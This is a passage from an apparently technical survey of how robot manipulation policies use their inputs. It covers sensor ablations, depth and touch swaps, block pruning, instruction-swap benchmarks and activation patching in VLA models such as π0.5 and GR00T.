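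To test use, they built levels with a short and a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short one. They added the probes' vector for "never" to the activations on squares along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They ran the test on 200 levels where the agent itself had to take the long route and 200 where it had to push a box along it. For comparison, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

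| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence of content-specific use. The agent had to make a series of moves that matched the edited plan and still finish the puzzle, which a badly disturbed network would be unlikely to do. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route after the edit.

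The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, though, and their success rates varied between sets, with a standard deviation of up to 38 points. One likely reason is that the levels offer only two routes, so anything that stops the agent from taking the short one can make it take the long one. The box results in layer 3 are the most convincing because random vectors almost never worked there. A stricter control would add a trained vector for the wrong direction at the start of the long route. If the agent still took that route, the "never" vectors alone would explain its detour.

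## Effect: from a changed action to a changed outcome

Bush and colleagues' edits to the Sokoban agent's plan changed a whole sequence of moves, not only the next one. A variable that a policy uses has an effect if changing it alters what happens when the robot runs in closed loop. Unlike use, which depends only on the network, effect also depends on the robot, the objects and the task.

To measure an effect, a researcher can run the policy twice from the same starting scene, once unchanged and once with the value $c'$ in place of $c$:

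$$E_Y = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(\tau_{c \to c'})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Y(\tau)\big].$$

Here $\tau$ is the full record of a run, and $Y$ is a number calculated from it. That number can describe any of three levels:

- the trajectory, such as the gripper's path or the speed of a joint
- the physical interaction, such as how hard the fingers press or what the arm hits
- task success, which is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 if it doesn't

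A difference that is large on one outcome measure can be invisible on another. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO tasks while one of the robot's two cameras either went black or kept repeating an old image. When the wrist camera failed from the start, one version of GR00T never completed a task with either fault. But contact forces stayed above 100 newtons for at least five consecutive steps (about a quarter of a second) in 33.3% of episodes with the frozen camera and in none with the black one. The simulator recorded only the largest force at each step, which could come from the robot hitting itself, so it is unclear what the arm was pressing against.

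### Small errors can shrink or grow

Whether a changed action matters depends partly on the steps that follow. Suppose that a changed activation moves the gripper an extra 1 mm to the left at every step, and that a share $k$ of the existing deviation remains after the policy's next correction:

$$e_{t+1} = k\,e_t + \delta, \qquad \delta = 1\ \text{mm}.$$

If each correction removes half of the deviation ($k = 0.5$), the gripper settles 2 mm off course. That doesn't matter for putting a bowl on a plate, but it might for fitting a peg into a tight hole. If the policy corrects nothing ($k = 1$), the gripper is 20 mm off course after 20 steps. A deviation can also lead to scenes that were rare in training, where the policy's actions get worse. With $k = 1.2$, the gripper is about 187 mm off course after the same 20 steps.

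Freezing the wrist camera image can have a large effect that builds up slowly. Suh and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between each commanded movement and the movement at the same step of a normal run. Over the first 20 steps, the median cosine was 1.00 for π0.5 and 0.99 for GR00T, so the robots moved in almost exactly the usual direction. Between steps 50 and 79, it was $-0.10$ and 0.07, so the directions were unrelated to the normal ones. An open-loop test on the first few images would have found almost no effect. Not all of this growth comes from compounding errors, because a frozen image also becomes more outdated with every step.

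### Another sensor can compensate

A policy may depend on one source of information and still do well without it, because a second source carries the same content. Suh and colleagues tested this with proprioception, a robot's readings of its own pose. In their simulations, these readings give the gripper's position, its angle and how far its fingers are open. They trained versions of each policy with and without proprioception, then had the simulator leave chosen objects or robot parts out of one camera's image without changing the physics.

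Hiding the arm and the palm of the gripper from the camera that views the whole scene reduced π0.5's success rate from 94.0% to 18.7% without proprioception, but only from 95.3% to 63.3% with it. A researcher who studied only the version with proprioception would conclude that the image of the robot matters much less.

A policy can't always compensate for missing information. When the team hid the objects from the wrist camera, both versions of π0.5 succeeded only 2.7% of the time. Proprioception can't help because the gripper's pose doesn't show where the bowl is. The scene camera still showed the bowl, but neither version could use that view to make up for the loss.

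### When success is already at its limit

An effect is hard to see in a success rate when the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. *GIFT* (Sarusi, 2026) gives a clear example at high success rates. A person wearing a glove with force sensors demonstrated how to grasp and hold a plastic cup. Sarusi trained two policies on these recordings with the same design, number of training steps and random seed. One received the fingertip forces, and the other received zeros in their place during both training and testing. Each then controlled a robot hand while the arm followed a fixed path. The hand has no touch sensors, so the system estimated its grip force from motor current.

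Sarusi fixed the number of attempts and the measurements in advance and alternated between the two policies. Each policy succeeded in all 25 of its attempts, but the median grip force was 53% lower with force inputs (1.20 newtons) than without them (2.55 newtons). The middle half of the attempts ranged from 0.99 to 1.50 newtons with force inputs and from 2.23 to 2.62 without them, so these ranges do not overlap. Force information therefore changed the physical interaction substantially without visibly affecting the success rate.

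The equal success rates don't show that force is irrelevant to holding a cup. A policy that fails one time in ten would still complete 25 attempts in a row about 7% of the time, and a more fragile cup might break under the firmer grip. The force result is also limited to one object in one position, and the operator who judged success knew which policy was running. The 25 attempts show how much one trained network varies from run to run, but not how much the results would change after a second round of training. They also don't prove that the gentler policy adjusts its grip to the current force reading. To test that, a researcher could feed that policy force readings from a firmer or lighter grip and measure how its fingers respond.

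The camera faults give examples where success was near zero. With the objects hidden from the wrist camera, proprioception didn't raise π0.5's success above 2.7%. But it reduced the share of steps in which the robot touched something other than its target from 12.6% to 9.5%, and the share of episodes in which another object moved by more than 2 cm from 32.7% to 20.0%. GR00T's success was zero with or without proprioception, but such contact fell from 6.9% to 4.9% of steps with it. The contact measure excludes the table but can include some intended contacts, such as with the surface where the robot has to put an object.

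A physical arm showed a similar pattern. With the wrist camera's image blacked out, π0.5 failed all ten attempts with proprioception and all ten without it. The arm typically came within 0.167 radians (about 10 degrees) of a joint limit with proprioception, and within 0.007 radians (less than half a degree) without it.

When the wrist camera froze at the start of an episode, π0.5 touched non-target objects in 19.5% of steps with proprioception and 12.6% without it, so proprioception did not always make the robot gentler. The compared policies were also trained separately, with only one run each, so some of the differences could come from variation between training runs.

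### What happens when a researcher zeroes a sensor

The easiest way to test whether a sensor matters is to replace its readings with zeros and run the robot. *FELT* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) did this with a robot arm that has pressure pads on its two fingers. In one task, the arm picks up a tilted test tube, turns it upright by pressing it against a rack, and inserts it. The same policy succeeded in 55% of attempts with real touch readings and in 20% with zeros.

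It would be easy to conclude that touch information is worth 35 percentage points. But a policy that the team trained without touch succeeded in 40% of attempts, so the drop has two parts:

$$\underbrace{55 - 20}_{35} = \underbrace{55 - 40}_{15} + \underbrace{40 - 20}_{20}.$$

The policy with real touch scored 15 points higher than a policy that never had touch. The remaining 20 points are the gap between a policy with a zeroed sensor and a policy that learned to work without one. These two policies have the same cameras and proprioception, so missing information about the tube can't explain the gap between them.

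There are two likely causes. The first policy may have learned less from its camera because touch was available in training. The zeros may also have disrupted its behavior. Pressure pads read close to zero when the fingers are empty, so zeros in the middle of an insertion falsely indicate that the robot isn't holding anything. The policy had probably never received that reading together with an image of a tube between its fingers.

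The team ran the same comparison on three other tasks, again with 20 attempts for each result:

| Task | Real touch | Same policy, touch zeroed | Trained without touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a test tube | 55% | 20% | 40% |
| Stack four cups | 35% | 20% | 25% |
| Wipe off marker with an eraser | 90% | 50% | 65% |
| Insert a triangular peg | 70% | 55% | 50% |

Zeroing the touch input lowered success more than training without touch did in three of the four tasks, but not in the peg task. With 20 attempts, 15 points is a difference of three successes, which could easily be chance in any one task. Li and colleagues later ran 40 attempts per policy with normal inputs. On the tube task, the policy trained with touch succeeded in 52.5% of attempts and the one trained without it in 35.0%, so the benefit of touch looks fairly stable. The researchers did not repeat the zeroing test.

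The touch-trained policy also received artificial touch readings, which a second network generated from the camera image. On the tube task, it succeeded 45.0% of the time with these readings, compared with 52.5% with real touch in the same set of trials. By the data-processing inequality, the artificial readings can't contain any information about the current scene that isn't in the image. So for this task, much of what the policy needs is a plausible touch signal, which can be generated from the camera image.

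### Fixed-checkpoint tests and retraining answer different questions

Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, give the two comparisons separate names. If $S$ is the success rate,

$$\text{reliance} = S_{\text{with}}(\text{real input}) - S_{\text{with}}(\text{altered input}),$$

$$\text{benefit} = S_{\text{with}}(\text{real input}) - S_{\text{without}}.$$

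A fixed-checkpoint test measures reliance by changing the input of one trained policy. An operator can use the result to predict what will happen if the sensor fails. With suitable controls, the test also shows whether the policy's success depends on the sensor's readings. Measuring benefit requires training a second policy without the input. A designer can use the comparison to decide whether the sensor is worth having, given what a policy can learn to do without it. For the test tube, reliance on touch was 35 points and the benefit of touch was 15.

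Benefit can also be larger than reliance. *PredTac* (Fan and Guo, 2026) studied simulated robots whose touch input a network estimates from the wrist camera and the robot's pose. When manipulating a barbed object, the controller succeeded in 52.0% of 300 runs with this input and 50.3% with touch removed. A separately trained controller that received only camera images succeeded in 43.3%. Reliance was therefore 1.7 percentage points and benefit was 8.7.

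Touch may have improved what the controller learned but mattered little once training was over. The two controllers may also differ for unrelated reasons, since each comes from a single training run. Fan and Guo therefore don't attribute the whole difference between them to touch content.

In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test on π0.5 in simulated kitchens. For the retraining comparison, they trained one version without the robot's state and five that receive it in different ways, such as through the text prompt or directly in the action expert. The state includes the position of the robot's base in the room as well as the arm's pose. On 45 short tasks, the version without state succeeded in 54.6% of attempts, and the other five in between 55.7% and 57.7%. Only the largest gain, 3.1 points for the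 text prompt, had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero (0.2 to 6.1 points).

For the fixed-checkpoint test, they took four recorded situations from each task, which gave 180 matched contexts for each way of supplying the state. In each context they computed the action twice with the same images, instruction and starting noise, once with the real state and once without it. To remove the state, they replaced its embedding with zeros or, when it was supplied in the text prompt, zeroed or masked it there. The actions changed, so these policies respond to the state.

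To find out whether the state improved the action, the team compared the change it produced with the gap from the action without state to the human demonstrator's action. When the state entered through the vision-language model, the change was 0.297 times as long as the gap, and the cosine of the angle between them was 0.245. When it entered in the action expert, the ratio was 0.174 and the cosine was 0.079.

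These numbers imply only a small improvement. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the lengths and $\theta$ is the angle, the share of the gap that remains after adding the state is

$$\frac{\lVert r - c \rVert}{\lVert r \rVert} = \sqrt{1 - 2\rho\cos\theta + \rho^2}.$$

Treating the averages as one typical case gives 0.97 for the first version, so the state brings the action about 3% closer to the demonstrator's. The second version gives 1.00, which means no improvement. This calculation is rough because averages can hide contexts where the state helps a lot. Zeros are also an unfamiliar input here, so some of the change may come from disturbing the policy.

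The effect on success, though small on average, also varied between tasks. Supplying the state in the text prompt raised success by 7.0 points on pick-and-place tasks but only 0.8 points on knobs and switches. Supplying it to the vision-language model as a separate token raised success by 6.1 points on doors and drawers and lowered it by 1.2 points on knobs and switches. Most of these figures come from single training runs, so the exact ranking may not replicate. They do suggest that, even for one policy design, whether proprioception helps depends on the task.

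### Replacing touch with touch from another run

A better fixed-checkpoint test gives the policy a realistic signal with the wrong content. Fan and Guo did this by swapping touch inputs between simulated runs, much as interchange swaps activations between runs. In the simplest version, they took the replacement input from a random run. In a stricter version, they took it from a run whose sequence of contact and no contact matched the original as closely as possible. In the strictest version, they also matched the strength and area of contact.

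They tested each condition on 300 runs per task. These are the success rates:

| Current touch input | Insert a USB plug | Barbed object | Turn a valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct estimate | 27.7% | 51.0% | 44.0% |
| Zeros | 12.7% | 45.7% | 37.0% |
| Random donor | 23.7% | 42.0% | 40.3% |
| Donor matched on contact | 23.3% | 47.0% | 42.3% |
| Donor matched on contact and intensity | 25.7% | 48.0% | 43.7% |
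| Correct estimate with its regions rearranged | 24.0% | 45.3% | 33.3% |

For the USB plug, replacing the touch signal with zeros lowered success by 15.0 points, while replacing it with touch from a random run lowered it by only 4.0. Both replacements remove the details of the current contact, so losing those details can't explain most of the damage from zeroing. For the barbed object, touch from a random run did more harm than zeros, which makes sense if a false contact signal can trigger the wrong movement.

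A matched donor leaves some of the correct information in place. If success hardly falls, the policy may still use touch, but it needs little beyond the properties that the donor shares with the original. Comparing donors can show how much those properties matter. For the barbed object, success fell by 9.0 points with the random donor and by 4.0 with the contact-matched donor, which suggests that information about when contact occurs accounts for about 5 points. For the USB plug, matching on contact made no difference.

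Differences of this size are uncertain because, with 300 runs per condition, the standard error of a difference is about 4 points if the runs are independent. Fan and Guo also describe the donor comparisons as exploratory.

The valve controller also seems sensitive to where on the finger contact occurs, since rearranging the regions of the touch map lowered performance by 10.7 points. Rearranging keeps every value and changes only its position, but like zeroing, it creates patterns that real contact may never produce. Moving the whole contact patch to another plausible place on the finger would be a cleaner test.

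### Depth from another scene and constant depth

Rasool and colleagues compared several controls in one study. They trained policies to pick up a cube in simulation, using colour images and a depth image that gives the distance to each point, and repeated this with three image encoders. For each combination they trained eight policies from different random seeds and tested each on 200 episodes, which makes their results more reliable than most in this area.

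These are the results with realistic measurement noise and no missing pixels, in percentage points of success:

| Image encoder | Benefit over colour alone | Drop with blank depth | Drop with depth from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9.9 | 40.4 | 8.1 |
| DINOv2 | 9.9 | 34.9 | 29.8 |
| MoGe-2 | 10.0 | 51.8 | 33.2 |

The blank depth image showed a flat surface at the scene's median distance. With this image, success was 25 to 42 points lower than for a policy trained on colour alone. Rasool and colleagues therefore suggest that about three-quarters of the measured reliance on depth may be a reaction to unfamiliar input, and they recommend using depth from another scene as a better test.

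The last column supports this explanation well for ResNet-18, where a realistic but wrong depth image did little harm. The support is weaker for the other two encoders, where depth from another scene did most of the harm that the blank image did. Those policies seem to depend heavily on what the depth image contains. However, wrong depth, unlike missing depth, contradicts the colour image, and a policy that relies on it may reach for a place where there is no cube.

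Measuring the benefit of depth also requires a control, because a policy with a depth input has extra layers that could help or hurt performance regardless of what the depth image contains. Rasool and colleagues therefore trained policies on a constant depth image, which keeps the extra layers but carries no information about the scene. In a second task, stacking one cube on another, exact depth raised success by 17.1 points over colour alone and constant depth raised it by 9.1 points, so about half of the apparent benefit came with the extra layers.

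In the cube-picking task with ResNet-18, constant depth lowered success by 7.1 points, and exact depth was 15.3 points better than constant depth. Of the four comparisons between exact and constant depth, only this one was statistically significant. It is unclear why an uninformative input helped in one task and hurt in another, but in both cases, comparing exact depth only with a colour-only policy would give a misleading estimate of the value of the depth information.

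A fixed-checkpoint test is more useful when it uses sensor faults that occur in practice. The wrist camera that the team measured returns no distance for about 16% of its pixels at the robot's working distance. MoGe-2 policies trained on complete depth fell 27.1 points below colour-only policies when tested with such gaps. Policies trained with the gaps avoided this drop, apparently by learning to ignore depth, even though about five-sixths of the wrist camera's depth image was still valid. Giving them depth from another scene changed their success by at most 2.4 points.

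### Removing half of the language blocks

Retraining can also hide how much a policy depended on part of its network. In *Drop-Then-Recovery*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed every second block from the 32-block language model inside OpenVLA-OFT. They trained the smaller network on LIBERO with the same number of steps and batch size as a full-sized one. The smaller policy succeeded in 98.3% of attempts, compared with 95.0% for the full-sized policy. Even a version with only the first and last blocks succeeded in 95.1%.

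These results show that a policy can learn the standard LIBERO tasks with far fewer blocks, but not that the full-sized policy did not use the other half. Sun and colleagues removed the blocks before training on LIBERO, so the two scores belong to different policies, and the remaining blocks could have learned to do what the removed blocks would have done.

By contrast, when they removed blocks from a policy that had already learned the tasks, without retraining it, success on the ten LIBERO Goal tasks fell from 98% to 78% with four blocks removed and to 18% with eight removed. Jabbour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Run with Scissors*, similarly found that pruning trained VLA policies drastically reduced their performance and increased safety violations, although a recovery method restored much of their performance.

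The 18% doesn't cleanly measure use either. Once eight blocks are missing, the later blocks receive activations unlike those in training, just as a blanked sensor gives a policy readings it doesn't normally get. The experiment therefore shows that the trained policy needed those blocks to work properly, but not which information it took from them.

The results also don't show that the policy can do without language. The instruction still enters the smaller network, and the "language" blocks process image tokens as well as words. When Sun and colleagues removed half of π0.5's language blocks and retrained it, success rose slightly on LIBERO, the standard benchmark, but fell from 81.4% to 77.6% on LIBERO-Plus. The largest drop was on tasks where the arm started in a different pose, from 60.3% to 49.7%. On reworded instructions, success fell from 70.9% to 65.8%.

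## Instructions: encoded by the policy, often overruled by the scene

A scene-preserving instruction swap can show whether the instruction determines what the robot does, which rewording the instruction cannot. The researcher resets the table to the same starting state, names a different object that the robot can see and reach, and records which object the robot goes for. The starting images and arm pose match the first run, so a policy that follows instructions should now go for the newly named object.

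For an old target $A$ and a new target $B$, the influence of the words on the choice is

$$F = P(\text{robot goes for } B \mid \text{instruction names } B) - P(\text{robot goes for } B \mid \text{instruction names } A).$$

$F$ is 1 if the robot always goes for $B$ when the instruction names it and never otherwise, and 0 if naming $B$ makes no difference. The second term matters because a gripper can bump into $B$ on its way to $A$. The studies below mostly report the first term, along with how often the robot still goes for $A$.

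### LIBERO-CF and LangGap

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, turned this test into a benchmark called LIBERO-CF (for "counterfactual"). They wrote 50 new, feasible instructions for LIBERO scenes and gave them to policies that had learned the original tasks. Their main measure is whether the gripper touches an object, so a robot gets credit for choosing correctly even if it then fumbles the grasp. Each cell gives the share of trials in which it touched the named object, then the share in which it touched the usual one:

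| New instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a former background object | 6.8% / 84.7% | 70.9% / 37.1% | 39.3% / 61.3% |
| Fetch a different object | 2.0% / 99.6% | 6.0% / 59.4% | 11.4% / 68.8% |
| Long task with new targets | 4.0% / 62.9% | 20.4% / 83.1% | 51.6% / 58.4% |
| Fetch an object absent from fine-tuning | 6.0% / 87.3% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 20.7% / 74.0% |

The two shares can add up to more than 100% because the gripper can touch both objects in one trial. OpenVLA-OFT hardly responds to the new instructions. The other two policies respond in some kinds of task but not others, so concluding that VLA policies ignore language would be too simple. Some of π0's 70.9% may be accidental contact, since the table doesn't show how often π0 touches those background objects when the instruction names the usual target.

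The policies completed the new task much less often. Averaged over the four groups, OpenVLA-OFT completed it in 0.4% of trials, π0 in 9.6% and π0.5 in 13.2%. They completed the old task, which they had not been asked to do, in 78.6%, 45.0% and 60.9% of the same trials, respectively.

Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, varied other parts of the instruction as well as the object. π0.5 completed 93.8% of the 40 original LIBERO tasks but only 21.4% of 59 new tasks in the same scenes. Its success depended on what had changed:

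- a different object to pick up: 29.3%
- opening a drawer instead of moving a bowl: 31.7%
- the other of two identical bowls: 11.0%
- a different place to put the object down: 0 of 260 attempts

The last result is the most surprising, because the robot only had to take the same object somewhere else. But the score counts completed tasks, so we can't tell from it whether the bowl ended up in its old place or fell on the way. The results for π0 are harder to interpret. It completed only 48.3% of the original tasks in this study, compared with 94.2% in Fang's, so a lack of skill may explain much of its low score of 8.6% on the new tasks.

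### Jiang and colleagues' target swaps

The trial with the tomato sauce and the BBQ sauce comes from the broadest of these studies. Jiang and colleagues used LIBERO's ten grocery scenes, each with six objects, and changed only the name of the object in "pick up the … and place it in the basket". Each grocery is the target of one of the ten original tasks, so the policies had learned to fetch BBQ sauce, but in a different scene from the one in this trial.

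The experiments covered two VLA policies and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. They also included tests of the VLA policies on a physical robot with six table layouts. A robot "goes for" an object if it makes a committed approach to it or tries to handle it.

| Setting | Policy | Goes for new target | Completes new task | Goes for old target | Completes old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
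| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Physical robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Physical robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

Learning to predict future images evidently did not make the world-action models follow the new instruction. The physical robot behaved much like the simulated one, so a quirk of the simulator is unlikely to explain this failure.

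π0.5 is a partial exception. In simulation it left the old target in 13.5% of trials, and in nearly all of those it went for the object that the instruction named. A policy that was merely confused would have spread its attempts over the five other groceries. So there is some content-specific use here, in roughly one trial in eight. The other three policies left the old target too rarely to support a similar conclusion.

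The size of this exception varies between studies. In LIBERO's grocery scenes, π0.5 completed the newly named task in 11.5% of Jiang's trials, 5.8% of Fang's and 37.7% of Hou and Zhao's. The studies used different sets of swaps, and Hou and Zhao found success rates from 0% to 80% on individual object swaps. They suggest that π0.5 succeeds when the new instruction happens to match a pattern from training. π0.5 failed most of the time in all three studies, but a single percentage would not mean much as a measure of how well it follows instructions.

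### Disturbed but rarely redirected

Changing the grocery named in the instruction made both policies worse at the original task, even when it did not redirect them to the new one. π0.5 completed the original task 98.2% of the time with the original instruction and 69.5% of the time when the instruction named another grocery. Successes on the new task account for only 11.5 points of this 28.7-point drop. LingBot-VA lost 15.2 points on the original task and completed the new one in 1.3% of trials.

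Jiang and colleagues found that unrelated sentences, like "Find the purple balloon and bring it to the volcano", disrupted the policies more. On the grocery tasks, success at the original task fell from 98.5% to 52.8% for GR00T, from 99.6% to 49.2% for LingBot-VA and from 100% to 87.0% for FastWAM. On the ten Goal tasks, which share one scene, all four policies fell to between 4.0% and 12.0%.

GR00T shows the clearest contrast between depending on an instruction and following it. Its performance fell by 45.7 points when nonsense replaced the instruction, so its actions depend on the words. But when the instruction named a different grocery, GR00T moved towards that grocery in only 1.3% of trials. The use measure $U_C$ is therefore well above zero, while the content-specific measure $S_C$ is probably close to zero. A researcher who tested only nonsense instructions could easily have concluded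 that GR00T follows instructions.

The study also has a milder test that replaces nouns with random ones. π0.5 still completed 96.6% of the grocery tasks and 81.5% of the Goal tasks. These small effects are less informative than they look, because the test replaces only words from a list of 45, which includes "basket", "butter" and "sauce" but not "ketchup", "milk" or "stove". In an instruction to put the ketchup in the basket, "basket" would be replaced but "ketchup" would remain.

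To find where in the computation the instruction affects the action, which closed-loop success can't show, Jiang and colleagues passed the activations after each layer of the action-generating network directly to the policy's output step. This gave a provisional action for each layer. They compared these actions under different instructions, keeping the images and starting noise the same. In all four policies, random sentences generally changed the actions most. Naming another visible object changed them less, and naming an absent object changed them least.

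This shows that the words reach the part of the network that produces movement. The difference between visible and absent objects also hints that the policy relates the name to the scene, but the comparison used only one recorded run per policy and one fixed sentence for each kind of change. The measure is a squared distance, so it can't show whether the action moved towards the named object, and in closed loop the action mostly didn't.

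### The decoded name and the attention maps

Jiang and colleagues used linear probes to recover the new object's name almost perfectly. They fitted the probes to activations from π0.5 and GR00T, averaged over the instruction's tokens, using 60 combinations of scene and target in simulation and 36 on the physical robot. The probes worked on held-out combinations before and after the policies were trained on these tasks.

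That result rules out the explanation that the policy loses the name altogether while processing the instruction, but it supports little else. The probe reads the tokens where the name enters the network, and a decoder applied to the raw text would also identify the object every time. A probe on the action tokens would be more useful for diagnosis because it could show whether the name reaches the action expert.

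They also estimated how much the action expert draws on each kind of input. For every source token, they multiplied its attention weight by the content it delivers, summed the results over layers and heads, and compared the lengths of the resulting vectors. Instruction tokens supplied 25.6% to 27.9% of the total for π0.5 on LIBERO, 9.7% on the physical robot and about 1.7% on a simulated two-armed benchmark. For GR00T, the corresponding shares were 18.5% to 23.4%, 13.5% and about 12%.

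Jiang and colleagues describe this as a weak contribution. That is debatable for LIBERO, where an instruction typically has a few dozen tokens and the images have hundreds, so a quarter of the total is a lot per token. The sauce example is more direct. The tokens for "BBQ sauce" attended mainly to the tomato sauce in the image, which would explain the robot's choice, but this is only one example.

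The last analysis concerns how training on LIBERO rearranges the instruction's activations. The team decomposed the activations from before and after training into 12 shared components, then calculated how much of each component's variation only the scene or only the target could explain:

$$U_{\text{scene}} = R^2_{ST} - R^2_T, \qquad U_{\text{target}} = R^2_{ST} - R^2_S.$$

$R^2_S$, $R^2_T$ and $R^2_{ST}$ are the shares of variance explained by the scene, by the target and by both together. In π0.5, from the second layer on, training raised the scene's share and lowered the target's in all 12 components, although the target's name was still encoded.

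This is consistent with a policy that has learned to identify its task from what is on the table. Jiang and colleagues add that neither the attention results nor the change in geometry establishes why the policies fail. To test a cause, they would have to intervene, for example by shifting the policy's attention from the tomato sauce to the BBQ sauce and checking whether the arm also moves to the BBQ sauce.

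### Running a policy without an instruction

If the scene already identifies the task, a policy should manage without any instruction. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested this on five VLA policies as part of a study with more than 420,000 simulated episodes. (Their Grant is not the one who studied abnormal activations.) These are some of the success rates from the November 2026 revision:

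| Policy | Tasks | Correct instruction | Empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | 92.0% | 58.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| π0.5 | Object | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| π0.5 | Spatial | 91.0% | 55.0% |
| π0.5 | Goal | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| X-VLA | Object | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| X-VLA | Goal | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Object | 93.0% | 70.0% |
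| GR00T N1.5 | Goal | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | Object | 89.2% | 0.0% |

On the Goal tasks, the success rate of every policy in the table drops sharply without an instruction. A policy that always did the same one of the ten tasks would score exactly 10%, which is about the same as the observed 12% and 10%. Fang and colleagues also removed the instruction and got 10.0% for OpenVLA-OFT and 10.2% for π0.5 on these tasks. Both results fit the information bound from *LangForce* much better than the blank-instruction results of Fei and colleagues.

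The policies differ most on the Object tasks, where the scene alone is enough to identify the task. OpenVLA-OFT barely needs the instruction there, but SmolVLA failed all 500 attempts without it. SmolVLA also failed all 12 attempts with a one-word or irrelevant prompt, so it may simply stall on unfamiliar text, and its failures don't show that it follows instructions better. The figures also vary between laboratories. Fang's team measured 56.6% for π0.5 on Object, while Grant's measured 31.6%.

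Grant and colleagues have considerably changed the conclusion they draw from such tests. In an early abstract, they wrote that the language pathway is "read but not used", because π0.5 seemed to do as well with an empty instruction as with the correct one. A mid-2026 draft of *Not All Features Are Created Equal* limited this claim to scenes in which vision alone identifies the goal. The November revision finds that the degree of dependence on language varies between policies and scenes, and is greatest where the scene does not determine the task.

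The numbers changed along with the claim. An early full version gave π0.5's success rate on Goal tasks with an empty instruction as 80.0% in one table and 0% in another. The revision reports 5.8% over 500 episodes, close to Fang's figure, so the strong claim no longer has much support.

For the "read" part of "read but not used", Grant and colleagues rely on a linear probe on late layers. They report that it identifies the category of prompt with over 99% accuracy in every policy that takes language, but give a separate figure only for π0.5 (99.3%). The categories include the correct instruction, an empty string, a negated instruction and one with the wrong object. A probe could separate some of these by sentence length alone, so this is weaker evidence of availability than a probe for the named object.

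π0.5 does fail some simple tests of meaning. When the instruction was "do not" followed by the task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. Changing the object's name also had no statistically significant effect on where the gripper finished, in 220 episodes on the Object tasks and 180 on the Goal tasks. Grant and colleagues infer that π0.5 needs an object's name to get going but doesn't use it to decide where to go. The first part fits the results with empty instructions. The second is too strong as a general statement, because π0.5 completes 92.6% of the Goal tasks, which it could not do from one starting scene unless something in the words told it where to go.

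All of these tests remove the instruction from a policy trained with instructions, so they measure how much the policy relies on them. *LangForce* also reports how much training with instructions helps. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, a policy trained without any instructions completed 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. The difference was only about three points because the test scenes resembled the training scenes closely enough to identify the task.

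### Replaying one task's activations during another

Grant and colleagues also intervened inside the policies. They recorded the activations of π0.5's action expert while it did one task (the donor), then ran the policy on another task and overwrote the last two of the expert's 18 layers with the recording at every step. To classify the resulting movement $a_t$, they compared its direction with the donor run and with a normal run of the second task:

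$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t,\, a_t^{\text{donor}}) - \cos(a_t,\, a_t^{\text{normal}}).$$

A positive value means the movement resembles the donor's more closely. By this measure, π0.5 followed the donor in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, and it completed the task in front of it in only 2.6%. When the team injected random vectors of the same length, the robot's movement resembled the donor's more closely in 45.5% of 200 episodes, which is about chance.

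Other policies gave weaker or less clear results. X-VLA followed the donor in 99.8% of cases excluding near-ties, but in 52.8% including them. The rate was 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. Overwriting SmolVLA's action expert redirected the robot in 78.6% of episodes, compared with 25.6% for its vision-language part.

The team repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a physical arm, a UR10e, using two tasks: putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking two blocks. With the block-stacking recording injected, the robot stacked blocks in 26 of 26 trials, although the instruction asked for the toy. With the toy recording injected and the instruction asking for stacking, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 trials, and in the other 8 it reached for the toy but failed to grip it. Without injection, it never did the recorded task. When the researchers moved the object used in the recorded task by 10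 to 15 cm, the arm went to the object's old position in 50 of 50 trials and closed its gripper on nothing.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy has learned movements tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace. The experiment is poor evidence for that, because of where the recording goes in. After the last layer of the action expert, all that remains is the step that converts activations into movement. As the paper's own appendix explains, overwriting these layers fixes the network's prediction at every denoising step, and the finished action is then

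$$a = a_{\text{donor}} + (\epsilon_{\text{current}} - \epsilon_{\text{donor}}),$$

where the two $\epsilon$ terms are the random numbers that each run started from. If the random numbers match, the donor's action comes out exactly. On the physical arm the team did match them, so the robot was in effect playing back recorded commands, and playback can't adjust to an object that has moved.

The control run supports the same conclusion. Given the donor task's instruction without injection, the arm reached for the moved object in its new position. A benchmark that Grant and colleagues cite is better evidence for the claim about coordinates. In that benchmark, moving the objects cut π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%.

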